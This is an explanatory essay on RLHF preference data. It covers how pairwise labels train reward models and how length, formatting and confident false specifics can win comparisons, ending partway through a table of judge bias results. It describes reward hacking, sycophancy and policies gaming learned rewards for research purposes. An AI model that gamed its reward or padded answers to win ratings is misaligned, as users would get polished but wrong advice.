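# Specificity, structure, explanation and professional tone in helpfulness preference data, and the risk of rewarding surface style

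## How comparisons between answers become a training reward

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. This makes it fluent but not very useful as an assistant, so developers train it further, partly on comparisons between answers. A person, or another language model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use thousands of these picks to train a second model to score any answer, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the collected picks are called preference data.

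Four qualities tend to help an answer win these comparisons: specificity (concrete facts and figures), structure (lists, headings, a visible order), explanation (saying why) and a professional tone. Better answers often have these qualities, but a wrong answer can have all four, so training may end up rewarding surface style. Surface style means the features of an answer that can change without affecting its claims, their truth or their usefulness.

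Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert adds the practical reason that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

### One question, four answers

Take the question "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" and four answers to it.

- The bare answer: "Three to four days."
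- The full answer gives the same three to four days under a short heading, with bullet points on cooling the rice within two hours and keeping it covered. It also gives the reason for the hurry: spores of the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* survive cooking, and in rice left warm they can grow and produce a toxin that reheating does not destroy.
- The false-number answer matches the full answer in layout, tone and length, and has the same true sentence about spores, but it gives the limit as ten days.
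- The two-country answer explains that official advice differs, gives both limits, and suggests the shorter one to anybody who wants to be careful.

The US Department of Agriculture gives three to four days for cooked leftovers in general, while the UK's Food Standards Agency tells people to eat leftover rice within 24 hours. The bare answer is therefore correct by the American standard but allows too much time by the British one, so the doubt in the two-country answer is warranted. The false-number answer is wrong by both standards, but a reader who doesn't already know the limit can't tell that from the answer alone.

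### Collecting the pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the answer somebody judged better. In an early Anthropic interface for collecting these labels, which Lambert reproduces, a paid rater talks with the model, sees two candidate replies and marks a preference between them. Some interfaces use a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's scale had eight points, so it had no midpoint for a tie.

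Anthropic, like other developers, discarded most of that detail by reducing the scale to a binary signal before training the reward model. A rater who finds the full rice answer slightly nicer than the bare one and a rater who is alarmed by the ten days in the false-number answer therefore produce the same kind of data.

The label is also purely relative. As Lambert points out, the "chosen" answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. If the false-number answer is paired with one that gives a month, a competent rater should choose the false-number answer, so even a good pair can have a wrong answer labeled "chosen".

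Preference data also comes from sources other than paid comparisons. Chat products let users pick the better of two replies or give a single reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, answers were scored one at a time, and the highest-scoring answer was then paired with a lower-scoring one drawn at random. In mathematics, a program can check the result and label the correct solution as chosen, without relying on human taste. Developers can do the same for instructions that a program can verify, such as starting every sentence with the letter g. Most everyday questions, including the rice question, have no comparable check, so somebody has to read the answers and judge them.

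People disagree about which of two answers is better. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites earlier work in which raters agreed with each other 73% of the time on general instructions, and humans agreed with the collected labels 76% of the time on summaries. Chance agreement would be 50%. Agreement drops further when the two answers are close in quality, which is a problem because a developer with a decent model will mostly be comparing such answers.

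The work is also expensive. Lambert describes a smaller contract of roughly $500,000, in which a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches and the buyer expects to throw away a good part of the early batches. He also reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders therefore study a handful of public datasets and infer what the private ones are like.

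### From labels to scores

A reward model is a language model altered to output one number for a prompt and an answer. Raters never supply such numbers. They only supply picks, so the developer needs an assumption that connects the two, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the gap between them:

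$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 1/(1 + 0.135), or 88%. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't change any prediction, because predictions depend only on the gap. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to another answer's score on the same prompt.

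Training uses the formula to infer scores from raters' choices. The reward model scores both answers in each pair, and the training procedure computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the chosen answer leads by 2, the penalty is 0.13. If the two scores are level, it is 0.69, and if the chosen answer trails by 2, it is 2.13. The procedure then adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the average penalty, and repeats this over the whole dataset. Because the model can't memorise a score for every future answer, it has to learn features that winning answers share.

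With binary labels, the size of a gap reflects how consistently raters choose one answer, not how much better that answer is, so a minor merit that everybody can see can outweigh a serious fault that few people catch. In an invented example, nine raters in ten prefer a bulleted version of an answer to a plain one. The gap that fits those odds is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. Most raters don't know the right figure for a number in the answer, so the version with the true number beats the version with a false one only six times in ten. That gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.4. If the two effects simply add, a bulleted answer with the false number beats a plain answer with the true one by 1.8 points, which the formula converts to an 86% chance of winning.

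Whether more careful labelling would fix this depends on the kind of error. Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of several sizes on the result. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Random mistakes like these moved the predicted probabilities towards 50% but mostly didn't change which answer the models ranked higher. A taste that raters share favours the same kind of answer in pair after pair, so its effects don't cancel out, and a larger dataset only lets the reward model learn it more exactly.

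### Training against the scores

The model in training, which the field calls the policy, now receives prompts and writes answers. The reward model scores each answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, so that the quantity to maximise is

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{distance from the starting model}$$

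where the distance is a statistical measure of how far the two models' output probabilities differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and β sets how tight the leash is. No rater is present at this stage. If headings raised the score in the comparisons, headings will raise it on prompts that no rater ever saw, and the policy will produce more of them. When the policy raises its measured reward while moving away from what the reward was meant to measure, the term is reward hacking.

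The reward model's scores are most reliable on answers like those in its comparisons, but training changes the policy, which soon writes different ones. Lambert therefore stresses "on-policy" data, meaning pairs collected from the current family of models, and cites Llama 2, for which Meta collected data in 14 stages. Fresh pairs let raters judge habits that the previous round created, but raters will mark those habits down only if they dislike them.

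Several variants of this pipeline matter for reading the evidence:

- In best-of-N selection, the developer leaves the policy alone, has it write N answers to a prompt, and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.
- Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline.
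- An AI judge is a language model that compares or grades answers directly, in place of a person.
- A rubric is a written list of criteria for one prompt (for rice: gives a limit within official advice, mentions prompt cooling), which a grader checks one at a time and combines into a score.

AI judges and rubrics change who evaluates the answers and in how much detail, but the output is still a reward. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of the preference data behind current leading models comes from people and how much from AI judges.

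### What raters are told to reward

Buyers of preference data give raters long instructions that set priorities and cover corner cases. The best-known public set is from OpenAI, for InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI asked raters to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Under "helpful", it listed clear language and answering the question the user meant to ask, and it warned against long, rambling answers. It told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

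NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets split the judgement of an answer into separate ratings. Raters in the original HelpSteer scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Complexity (how much expertise the writing seems to need) and verbosity (how much detail there is relative to the request) describe an answer rather than judge its quality. Because verbosity is rated separately, a developer can check whether length is driving the helpfulness score. On the rice question, the full answer and the false-number answer should differ only in their correctness scores, provided the rater looks the number up.

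So neither scheme has an instruction to prefer long or heavily formatted answers, and the InstructGPT instructions discourage them. Lambert still lists verbosity and formatting habits among the common biases of preference data. He attributes them to raters' own tendencies, which labelling criteria often don't cover. He thinks these two biases are easier to detect and correct than sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user.

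### What developers say they want

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec on how its models should behave. OpenAI described the first draft, *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), as guidelines for researchers and for the data labelers who work on RLHF, which links it directly to preference data. The Spec is a target, not a description of current behaviour. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, call it a "north star" and present a test suite for measuring how well models follow it.

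In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. The assistant should express doubt whenever that would or should change what the user does, and more plainly when a mistake could do harm. It should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless asked for them. Two rules directly concern specificity: the assistant should leave out inessential details it is unsure of and round numbers it is unsure of. In OpenAI's example, a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, and "over 100" complies with the Spec while "127" violates it.

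The rice answers are hard for a rater to place on that scale. For an American reader, the full answer belongs at the very top and the answer with the false number at the very bottom, yet the two look the same. For a reader whose country the assistant doesn't know, the two-country answer is arguably the best of the four, because the difference between one day and four would change what a careful person does.

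OpenAI's published aims for form are broader. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier edition, gives the goal of the formatting guidance as "clarity and usability", whether the answer comes as bullet points, code or speech. The 2024 defaults, listed in *Introducing the Model Spec*, included being "thorough but efficient". Under the October 2025 edition, the assistant's tone should be approachable in settings from chit-chat to professional work, so long as the style adds to the help and doesn't distract from it. OpenAI has revised the Spec since, most recently in August 2026, when it added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

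OpenAI's product updates suggest that its models had taken some of these aims too far. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, cut back on "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", a change OpenAI credited to user feedback. In May, OpenAI said an update to the model's successor, GPT-5.5 Instant, would bring "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". OpenAI doesn't attribute the earlier habits to preference training in the notes, and other causes are possible, but one would expect such habits if comparisons had rewarded length and lists a little too much.

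Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies less on rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, its statement of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, it says that it generally prefers to cultivate judgement, and it defines helpfulness by what the person needs. That includes the immediate request (read neither too literally nor too liberally), the goal behind it, and "background desiderata", the unstated standards that a response should meet. Length and layout seem to belong among those standards, so the right form for the rice answer depends on whether the person asking is standing at the fridge or writing a kitchen manual. Anthropic rejects "hedge-everything" help, and its list of what honesty requires, as quoted by thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, includes being calibrated, which means being only as confident as the evidence supports. Anthropic also warns in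 the constitution against technology that serves people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment. A preference label is a short-term measurement almost by definition, because it records which answer somebody liked better just after reading both, usually well before anyone has acted on the advice.

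## Telling a real merit from a sign of merit

A preference label doesn't record why an answer won. If answers with headings keep winning, the headings may have helped the raters, the same answers may have had something else that helped, or the pattern may be a quirk of one dataset. The reward model receives the same training signal in each case. Counting wins can't distinguish these cases, so a developer needs other evidence to decide whether the signal needs correcting.

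### Three roles a quality can play

A quality of an answer is a merit when removing it would leave the reader worse off. The full rice answer includes the instruction to cool the rice within two hours. Without that detail, a reader could keep to the three-day limit and still eat rice that had been left warm all evening.

A quality is a sign of merit when it usually accompanies good answers without making them good. People who know a subject tend to give exact figures, so an exact figure is some evidence of knowledge. But a language model can give an exact figure without knowing the subject, as with the ten days in the false-number answer.

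A quality can also be linked to winning only because of how somebody chose the prompts or generated the answers. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found an example in Community Alignment, a public preference dataset. Answers there that emphasised sustainability and eco-friendly options won 34 percentage points less often, with length held equal. Three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmental causes is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that these answers lost because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalise the topic when a user asks about it.

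A sign of merit is reliable only while nobody produces it for its own sake. Once training favours exact figures, answers will include them whether or not they are based on knowledge, so they stop being evidence of it. A real merit doesn't lose its value in this way. For example, a useful warning stays useful however the model came to include it.

Whether a quality is a merit can also depend on the prompt. Numbered steps help someone changing a tyre but would be badly out of place in a letter of condolence, so an average over thousands of prompts may mix cases where the steps helped with cases where they made the response worse.

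*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) sorts features by the developer's intention. Target features are the values that a dataset is supposed to teach, and spoiler features are whatever else the reward model picks up. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,800 pairs, for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the targets, and the other 17, including eloquence and positive sentiment, were spoilers. A regression then estimated how many points each feature added to a reward model's score when the other labelled features stayed the same. Before training on this dataset, the reward model scored harmless answers 0.85 points below harmful ones; afterwards it scored them 2.09 points above. Eloquence added 1.40 points before training and 0.81 after.

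Training therefore taught the intended value and weakened an unintended one without removing it. The remaining 0.81 points are not necessarily a fault, because "unintended" refers only to the developer's plan. Readers still benefit if an eloquent answer is easier to follow. The labels are also less reliable than the precise figures suggest. Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when a different language model did the labelling.

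### Length as the model case

Researchers have studied length more closely than any other stylistic feature, and it shows how easily a sign of merit can be confused with a real one. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies on three kinds of helpfulness data: human comparisons of long-form answers (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack Exchange), and machine-generated pairs of conversational replies (RLCD). They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, which is small and old by current standards. Training raised its average answer length on all three datasets, from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

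Training also raised the reward, and the researchers measured how much of the rise came with the extra length. They sorted answers from before and after training into length bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each bin. A policy that had learned to write better answers of the same length would score higher within the bins. On WebGPT, the gain within bins was 0.02 points out of a total gain of 0.82, or about 2%. It was 27% of the total gain on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange, where the answers had started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

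Singhal and colleagues then threw out the reward model and rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length:

$$\text{reward} = 1 - \left| \frac{\text{length}}{\text{target length}} - 1 \right|$$

Training with a reward based only on length did about as well as ordinary training with a reward model learned from thousands of preferences. On WebGPT, a panel of simulated raters built on OpenAI models preferred the length-trained model's answers to the starting model's in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for ordinary training. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack Exchange, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

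Other results from the same experiment suggest that the simulated raters did not simply like long answers. When the researchers drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, these answers averaged 141 tokens on WebGPT and were preferred only 48% of the time. The length-trained policy reached its 56% with an average of 118 tokens. Without the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, length training produced answers averaging 167 tokens and a win rate of 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages padding, such as repetition, so the policy has to reach its target length by being more descriptive. If they are right, length was a sign of merit in this setting, and training for length happened to produce some of that merit too.

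The learned reward models still relied on length more than their data seemed to justify. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the WebGPT label 55.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet when the WebGPT reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, the scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with the answers' lengths, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The researchers tracked individual pairs through training and found that the model's predictions for most of them were close to 50/50. Its confident predictions mostly favored the longer answer, as did the great majority of its confident mistakes.

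As a check, they balanced the data so that longer answers no longer had an advantage. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores stopped correlating with length, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62 despite the balancing.

These results show that length and reward rose together and that the reward models used length as a shortcut, but they don't show whether the extra length was useful to readers. Singhal and colleagues grant that length "may be a legitimate feature to optimize for", since longer answers can be more informative. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) allows for this by dividing quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers things like trustworthiness and doesn't depend on length. Information mass does depend on length,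 and is roughly how much an answer contains that couldn't be predicted from the question. A second safety tip would add information mass to the rice answer, while rephrasing the first would mostly add words. Comparing scores within length bins can't separate added information from added words, because longer answers in ordinary data usually have more of both.

### What it takes to call a preference a bias

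People often argue that raters favour some stylistic feature, and that preference data are therefore biased. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Answers with the feature win more often than answers without it.
2. The feature caused those wins, and they didn't come from something that tends to accompany it.
3. The feature did not help the reader.
4. The labels therefore reward something other than helpfulness, and a reward model trained on them will do the same.

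A preference dataset can show that answers with a feature win more often, but that isn't enough to show that the feature caused the wins. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs only one answer has headings, and that raters ignore headings and judge by accuracy, with the more accurate answer winning 70% of the time. In 80 of the pairs, the more accurate answer came from a stronger model that also uses headings, so the answer with headings wins 56 of those. In the other 20, the plain answer is more accurate, and the answer with headings still wins 6. Answers with headings therefore win 62 of the 100 pairs.

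Even when a feature is proven to make answers win, raters' preference for it isn't necessarily a bias, because the feature may make those answers more helpful. If a heading helps someone standing at the fridge find a food's storage limit faster, a rater who rewards the heading is rewarding helpfulness. Calling headings "surface style" assumes that they didn't help, because the term covers only features that can change without affecting an answer's usefulness.

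When two answers contain the same claims, raters' liking for a feature is some evidence that it helped them, because an answer that is pleasant to read is often easy to read. But raters usually judge on behalf of somebody else and don't need the answer themselves, so their liking isn't enough to show that the feature helps the people who do. To show whether it helps, a researcher would need a measure other than preference. For a question about how long leftover rice keeps, this could be how quickly people find the limit in the answer, whether they remember it the next day, or whether they throw the rice out in time.

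A reward model may fail to learn a bias in the labels it is trained on. It may also learn a correlation that no rater acted on, such as the hypothetical one with headings, because headings do predict the label. Whether a feature influenced raters therefore matters less when predicting what a reward model will learn.

### Regression on natural pairs

One way to test the argument is to estimate from existing pairs how each feature relates to winning while holding other features constant. Researchers usually have to think of the features first, but *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al.) introduces WIMHF, a method that finds them automatically.

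They convert each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content and manner, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds its input from a few components, then learns 32 recurring kinds of difference for each dataset. On average about four of them apply to any one pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a given difference is strong and puts it into words, such as "uses emojis". A second language model tries the description out on 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the description doesn't track it there. What remains goes into a logistic regression:

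$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here *z* is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, *ℓ* is the difference in their word counts, and σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The coefficient β measures the feature's association with winning among pairs with the same difference in length. The researchers also convert β into a change in win rate, such as the 34 points for sustainability, which is easier to read.

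They ran this on seven datasets: votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, upvotes from Reddit, HH-RLHF, Community Alignment, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, and the mixture behind the open model Tulu 3. The features seem to capture much of what drives choices. On average, they achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Some Community Alignment raters had explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of those explanations matched at least one of the features active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

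Movva and colleagues distinguish between the preferences a dataset can measure and those its raters express. A dataset can measure a preference for a feature only if the paired answers differ on it. Raters in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but compared answers generated in different ways. PRISM used 21 language models, and its pairs differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment used a single model, prompted to give four answers with diverse values, so its pairs differ in topic and outlook while the style stays fairly constant. A dataset may therefore show no preference for a style only because its raters never had a choice between styles.

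Across the datasets, raters tended to prefer direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting. Most other preferences varied, and some reversed. For example, flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. These reversals fit better with raters judging style by what suits the setting than with raters rewarding it by reflex, which would probably favor the same style everywhere. However, the datasets also drew on different people.

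The method has limits as a test of bias. It finds correlations, and Movva and colleagues say in a footnote that they can't be sure the features influenced anybody's choice. They add that models can learn features that aren't causal, which makes the method better suited to predicting what a reward model will learn than to explaining what raters wanted. The method holds only length constant, so if more accurate answers tend to have a certain feature, the effect of accuracy will be attributed to that feature, as happened with the headings in the imaginary example. Holding length constant can also hide real differences in quality, since some of the words that make an answer longer may also make it better.

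The most serious limit for anyone asking whether style beats truth is that the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, before the analysis, though they kept the doubtful cases. This filter makes sense in a study of subjective taste, but it also removes most of the pairs in which a polished false answer could have been compared with a plain true one. A strict version of it would discard the rice question, which has official answers.

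### Rewriting an answer to change one feature

The alternative is to run an experiment that changes a single feature of one answer and checks whether the score moves. Language models make the rewriting easy, but they also tidy up other parts of the answer. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting the answer twice.

Their clearest demonstration uses film reviews and a feature that shouldn't matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. They put typos into 30% of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel, and asked GPT-4o to change only the opening. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, so it looked as if starting with a vowel had lowered its reward by 2 points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites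 have clean spelling, so comparing them gives the correct effect, which is zero.

Over the whole set, comparing the original reviews and using a single rewrite both gave a false effect that grew as the researchers added more typos. With a double rewrite, the measured effect stayed near zero.

The correction depends on two assumptions. The rewriter must make the same sort of unwanted changes in both directions, and those changes must have the same effect on the score whether or not the tested feature is present. Typos fit both assumptions well. Length fits them less well, because a model tends to add content when it expands an answer and cut content when it shortens one. There is also no independent standard for a good rewrite, so Reber and colleagues judge the rewrites by reading them.

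That caution applies to their findings on length. In several high-ranking reward models, a simple comparison of long and short answers showed a much larger effect than the double rewrite did. They conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. One model's developers had designed it to correct an earlier model's biases, including the one towards length. Measured by the double rewrite, it improved less than it had seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity instead.

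This doesn't necessarily contradict Singhal and colleagues. They measured how scores vary with length in answers that a policy writes, where longer answers often contain more. The double rewrite measures what happens to scores when a language model is told to add length and change nothing else. A reward model that responded to content would show a strong relation between length and score in ordinary answers and a weak one in rewritten pairs. The studies also used different reward models, which may explain some of the gap.

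### Comparing models with people on rewritten pairs

A reward model's preference for a feature is more worrying if people don't share it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore showed rewritten pairs to people as well as to models. They tested five features they considered likely faults: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy.

For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write an answer to each, rewrite it to have more of the feature, and then rewrite that version to have less. The two rewrites formed the pair. Most of the questions for length, structure and jargon came from real users of Chatbot Arena, like those in ordinary preference data. Four open reward models, all trained on the public Skywork collection, scored the pairs. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as judges and compared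 the answers directly. Three paid crowd workers in the US and the UK also judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the questions required expertise in language technology, so three of the researchers did the human judging themselves.

The study reports two measures. Let *m* be 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature in a given pair and 0 if it doesn't, and let *h* record the human majority's choice in the same way. Over *N* pairs,

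$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Skew is how often the model goes for more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people. (The term has nothing to do here with how confident an answer sounds.)

A model can have the same skew as people and still be badly miscalibrated. In a set of ten pairs, for example, the model might prefer the version with more jargon in pairs 1 to 6, while people prefer it in pairs 1, 2, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Both have a skew of 60%, but they disagree on eight of the ten pairs, so the miscalibration is 80%. If both had preferred jargon in pairs 1 to 6, the skews would be the same and the miscalibration would be zero. A difference in skew does set a minimum for miscalibration. If the model had chosen jargon nine times and people five times, they would have to disagree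 on at least four pairs.

Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly the amount of a feature correlated with being preferred. The average correlation was slightly negative for people (−0.12) and moderately positive for the reward model (+0.36). Results varied widely between features, with disagreement lowest for structure and highest for vagueness and jargon.

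The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it only 33.7% of the time. So people tend to prefer the shorter version when a rewriter adds the length, as one would expect if length in ordinary answers is mostly a sign of something else. It is less clear why the reward models favoured length. The researchers examined 2,500 of the training pairs and found that length was related to the labels in much the same way as to people's choices on the rewritten pairs. The training labels therefore don't seem to have favoured length, yet the reward models did, much as the RLCD model had kept its correlation after balancing.

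The 39.4% needs context because people also disagree with each other. Depending on the feature, between 14% and 28% of individual votes went against the majority of three, after the researchers set aside ties and three-way splits. Length was at the top of that range. Random voting between two options would produce 25%, and allowing tie votes can push that slightly higher, so the raters agreed on particular pairs about as often as chance would predict. Their overall preference for shorter answers is probably real, but which pairs went the other way looks random, and no model can predict that. For length, then, the difference in skew is better evidence than the number of disagreements.

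When a reward model disagrees with a human label, either could be wrong. Revel and colleagues found that the reward model contradicted the human label in 26% of the HH-RLHF pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed with it both before and after training on the dataset, compared with 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed both times. Some of those labels may be careless, or the two models may share a bias, since both depend on the text that language models learn from.

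The rewrites may also have changed more than style. The instruction for length was to make the answer longer and change nothing else. But in the sample that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the short answer lists the benefits of exercise, and the long one adds that a session should last at least 30 minutes and that stress relief involves the hormone cortisol. A reader might reasonably want these new claims. Vagueness isn't a matter of surface style either, because a vaguer answer claims less. Nearly all the features were on the list because researchers already suspected them, so the averages describe a set of likely faults and shouldn't be generalized to all style features.

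The study also uses the human majority as its only standard, without checking whether the answers were true or helped anyone do anything. The method is therefore good at detecting preferences that models have and people lack, but it cannot detect the ones they share. If the raters and the reward model both chose the rice answer with the false number over the bare one, the miscalibration for that pair would be zero.

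## Specificity and whether the specifics are true

The rice answer with the false number gives a cook useful details that the bare answer lacks, such as the two-hour limit for cooling. A rater who doesn't check the ten-day figure will reward it along with the true ones.

### What makes a claim specific

The more possibilities a claim rules out, the more specific it is. "The official American limit for leftovers is under a month" rules out very little, "under a week" rules out more, and "three to four days" rules out more still. The more specific claim can never be more probable than the vaguer one, because whenever "three to four days" is true, "under a week" is true as well. A model that doesn't know the limit can therefore always make its claim safer by making it vaguer.

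Specificity is easy to confuse with length. The bare answer is specific in four words, while "How long rice keeps depends on a number of factors, so it is best to use your judgement" takes eighteen and rules out almost nothing. The full answer makes several more claims than the bare one, but its claim about the limit is no more specific. A specific claim can also be irrelevant or false. It is true that *Bacillus cereus* is a rod-shaped bacterium, but that doesn't help anyone decide how long to keep leftover rice. "Ten days" is false but, if anything, more specific than "three to four days", because it names a single number.

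The two-country answer is the most specific of the four about the limit, though it may sound the least definite. It ties each figure to a country, so a reader could look up either country's limit and find out if the answer is wrong.

Developers have good reason to reward specific claims, because people can act on them and check them. A cook told to "cool the rice within two hours" doesn't have to guess what "promptly" means. Anyone who doubts the ten-day figure can find that it is wrong by looking up the official advice, but no source could contradict "don't keep it too long". If developers penalised errors and gave no credit for specifics, a model would do best by writing vague answers that contain no errors but are no use to anyone.

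### How much specifics help an answer win

People seem to favour concrete answers in several preference datasets. Movva and colleagues use a method that finds recurring differences between paired answers. They report that in Community Alignment, answers that emphasised actionable steps over abstract advice about mindset won 17 percentage points more often, with length held equal. In PRISM, answers to prompts about abortion won 11 points more often when they gave substantive information. Some of the competing answers declined to engage, so part of that gap may come from a dislike of refusals.

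On Reddit, answers did 10 points better when they offered anecdotes or encouragement in place of actionable guidance. This may not be an exception to the preference for specific answers, because an anecdote can describe in detail what happened to one person even if it doesn't tell the reader what to do.

Votes on image questions show the same pattern. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) analysed 30,000 conversations in which Chatbot Arena users asked about an image and voted between two anonymous models. The researchers measured specificity by counting named entities, such as people, places and organisations, and added this count to a Bradley–Terry model alongside length and formatting. The coefficient was 0.13 for named entities and 0.27 for length. In an otherwise even contest, a one-unit advantage on the scaled measure would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to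 53% for named entities and to 57% for length.

The effect of named entities depended on the question. When users asked the model to identify something in the picture, the coefficient for named entities was 0.25, higher than the 0.17 for length. For homework problems, the named-entity coefficient was only 0.08. These results are roughly consistent with voters caring about names mostly when they have asked for one.

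However, the count includes correct and incorrect names alike. A user who uploads a photograph of an unfamiliar building may not know whether the model has named it correctly. Chou and colleagues caution that the votes measure preference, not factual accuracy, although voters may take accuracy into account.

Tests of AI judges can address this problem by pairing a wrong, specific answer with a better, plainer one. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) defined "concreteness bias" as the tendency to give more credibility to answers with specific details, including numbers, citations of authorities and complex terminology. After collecting cases in which AI judges had picked the worse answer, they guessed at the reasons and kept a guess if further examples of the same pattern misled most of the judges.

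Their benchmark has 14 pairs for concreteness, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. PandaLM, an early open model fine-tuned for judging, chose correctly 14% of the time, GPT-3.5 61% and GPT-4o 93%. Two reward models made no mistakes. With so few pairs, one more misjudged pair would lower a score by 7 points, and the researchers chose the examples because judges had trouble with them. A more surprising side result is that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score on these pairs rose from 54% to 93% when they trained it as a judge on 268,000 examples from existing preference datasets. On this small test, at least, ordinary preference data reduced the bias.

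A newer and larger test, JudgeBiasBench, comes from Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. It covers 12 biases, and the researchers built the part on concreteness in three steps:

1. They sampled 500 pairs with human labels from HelpSteer3, a later dataset in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, leaving out pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one.
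2. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, removed specific details from the better answer and added some to the worse one, keeping the rest as close to the original as it could.
3. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept the 362 on which it still agreed with the human label.

In their illustration, the better answer is that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the worse one is that 0.110 is greater than 0.90 by 0.20. The extra digits make the false claim look carefully worked out. The researchers then took the pairs a judge had got right before the rewriting and counted how many it got wrong afterwards.

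| Judge or reward model | Correct judgements that flipped |
|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.5% |
| Prometheus (fine-tuned for judging) | 68.6% |
| Auto-J (fine-tuned for judging) | 75.1% |
| Seven reward models | 7.8% to 38.2% |

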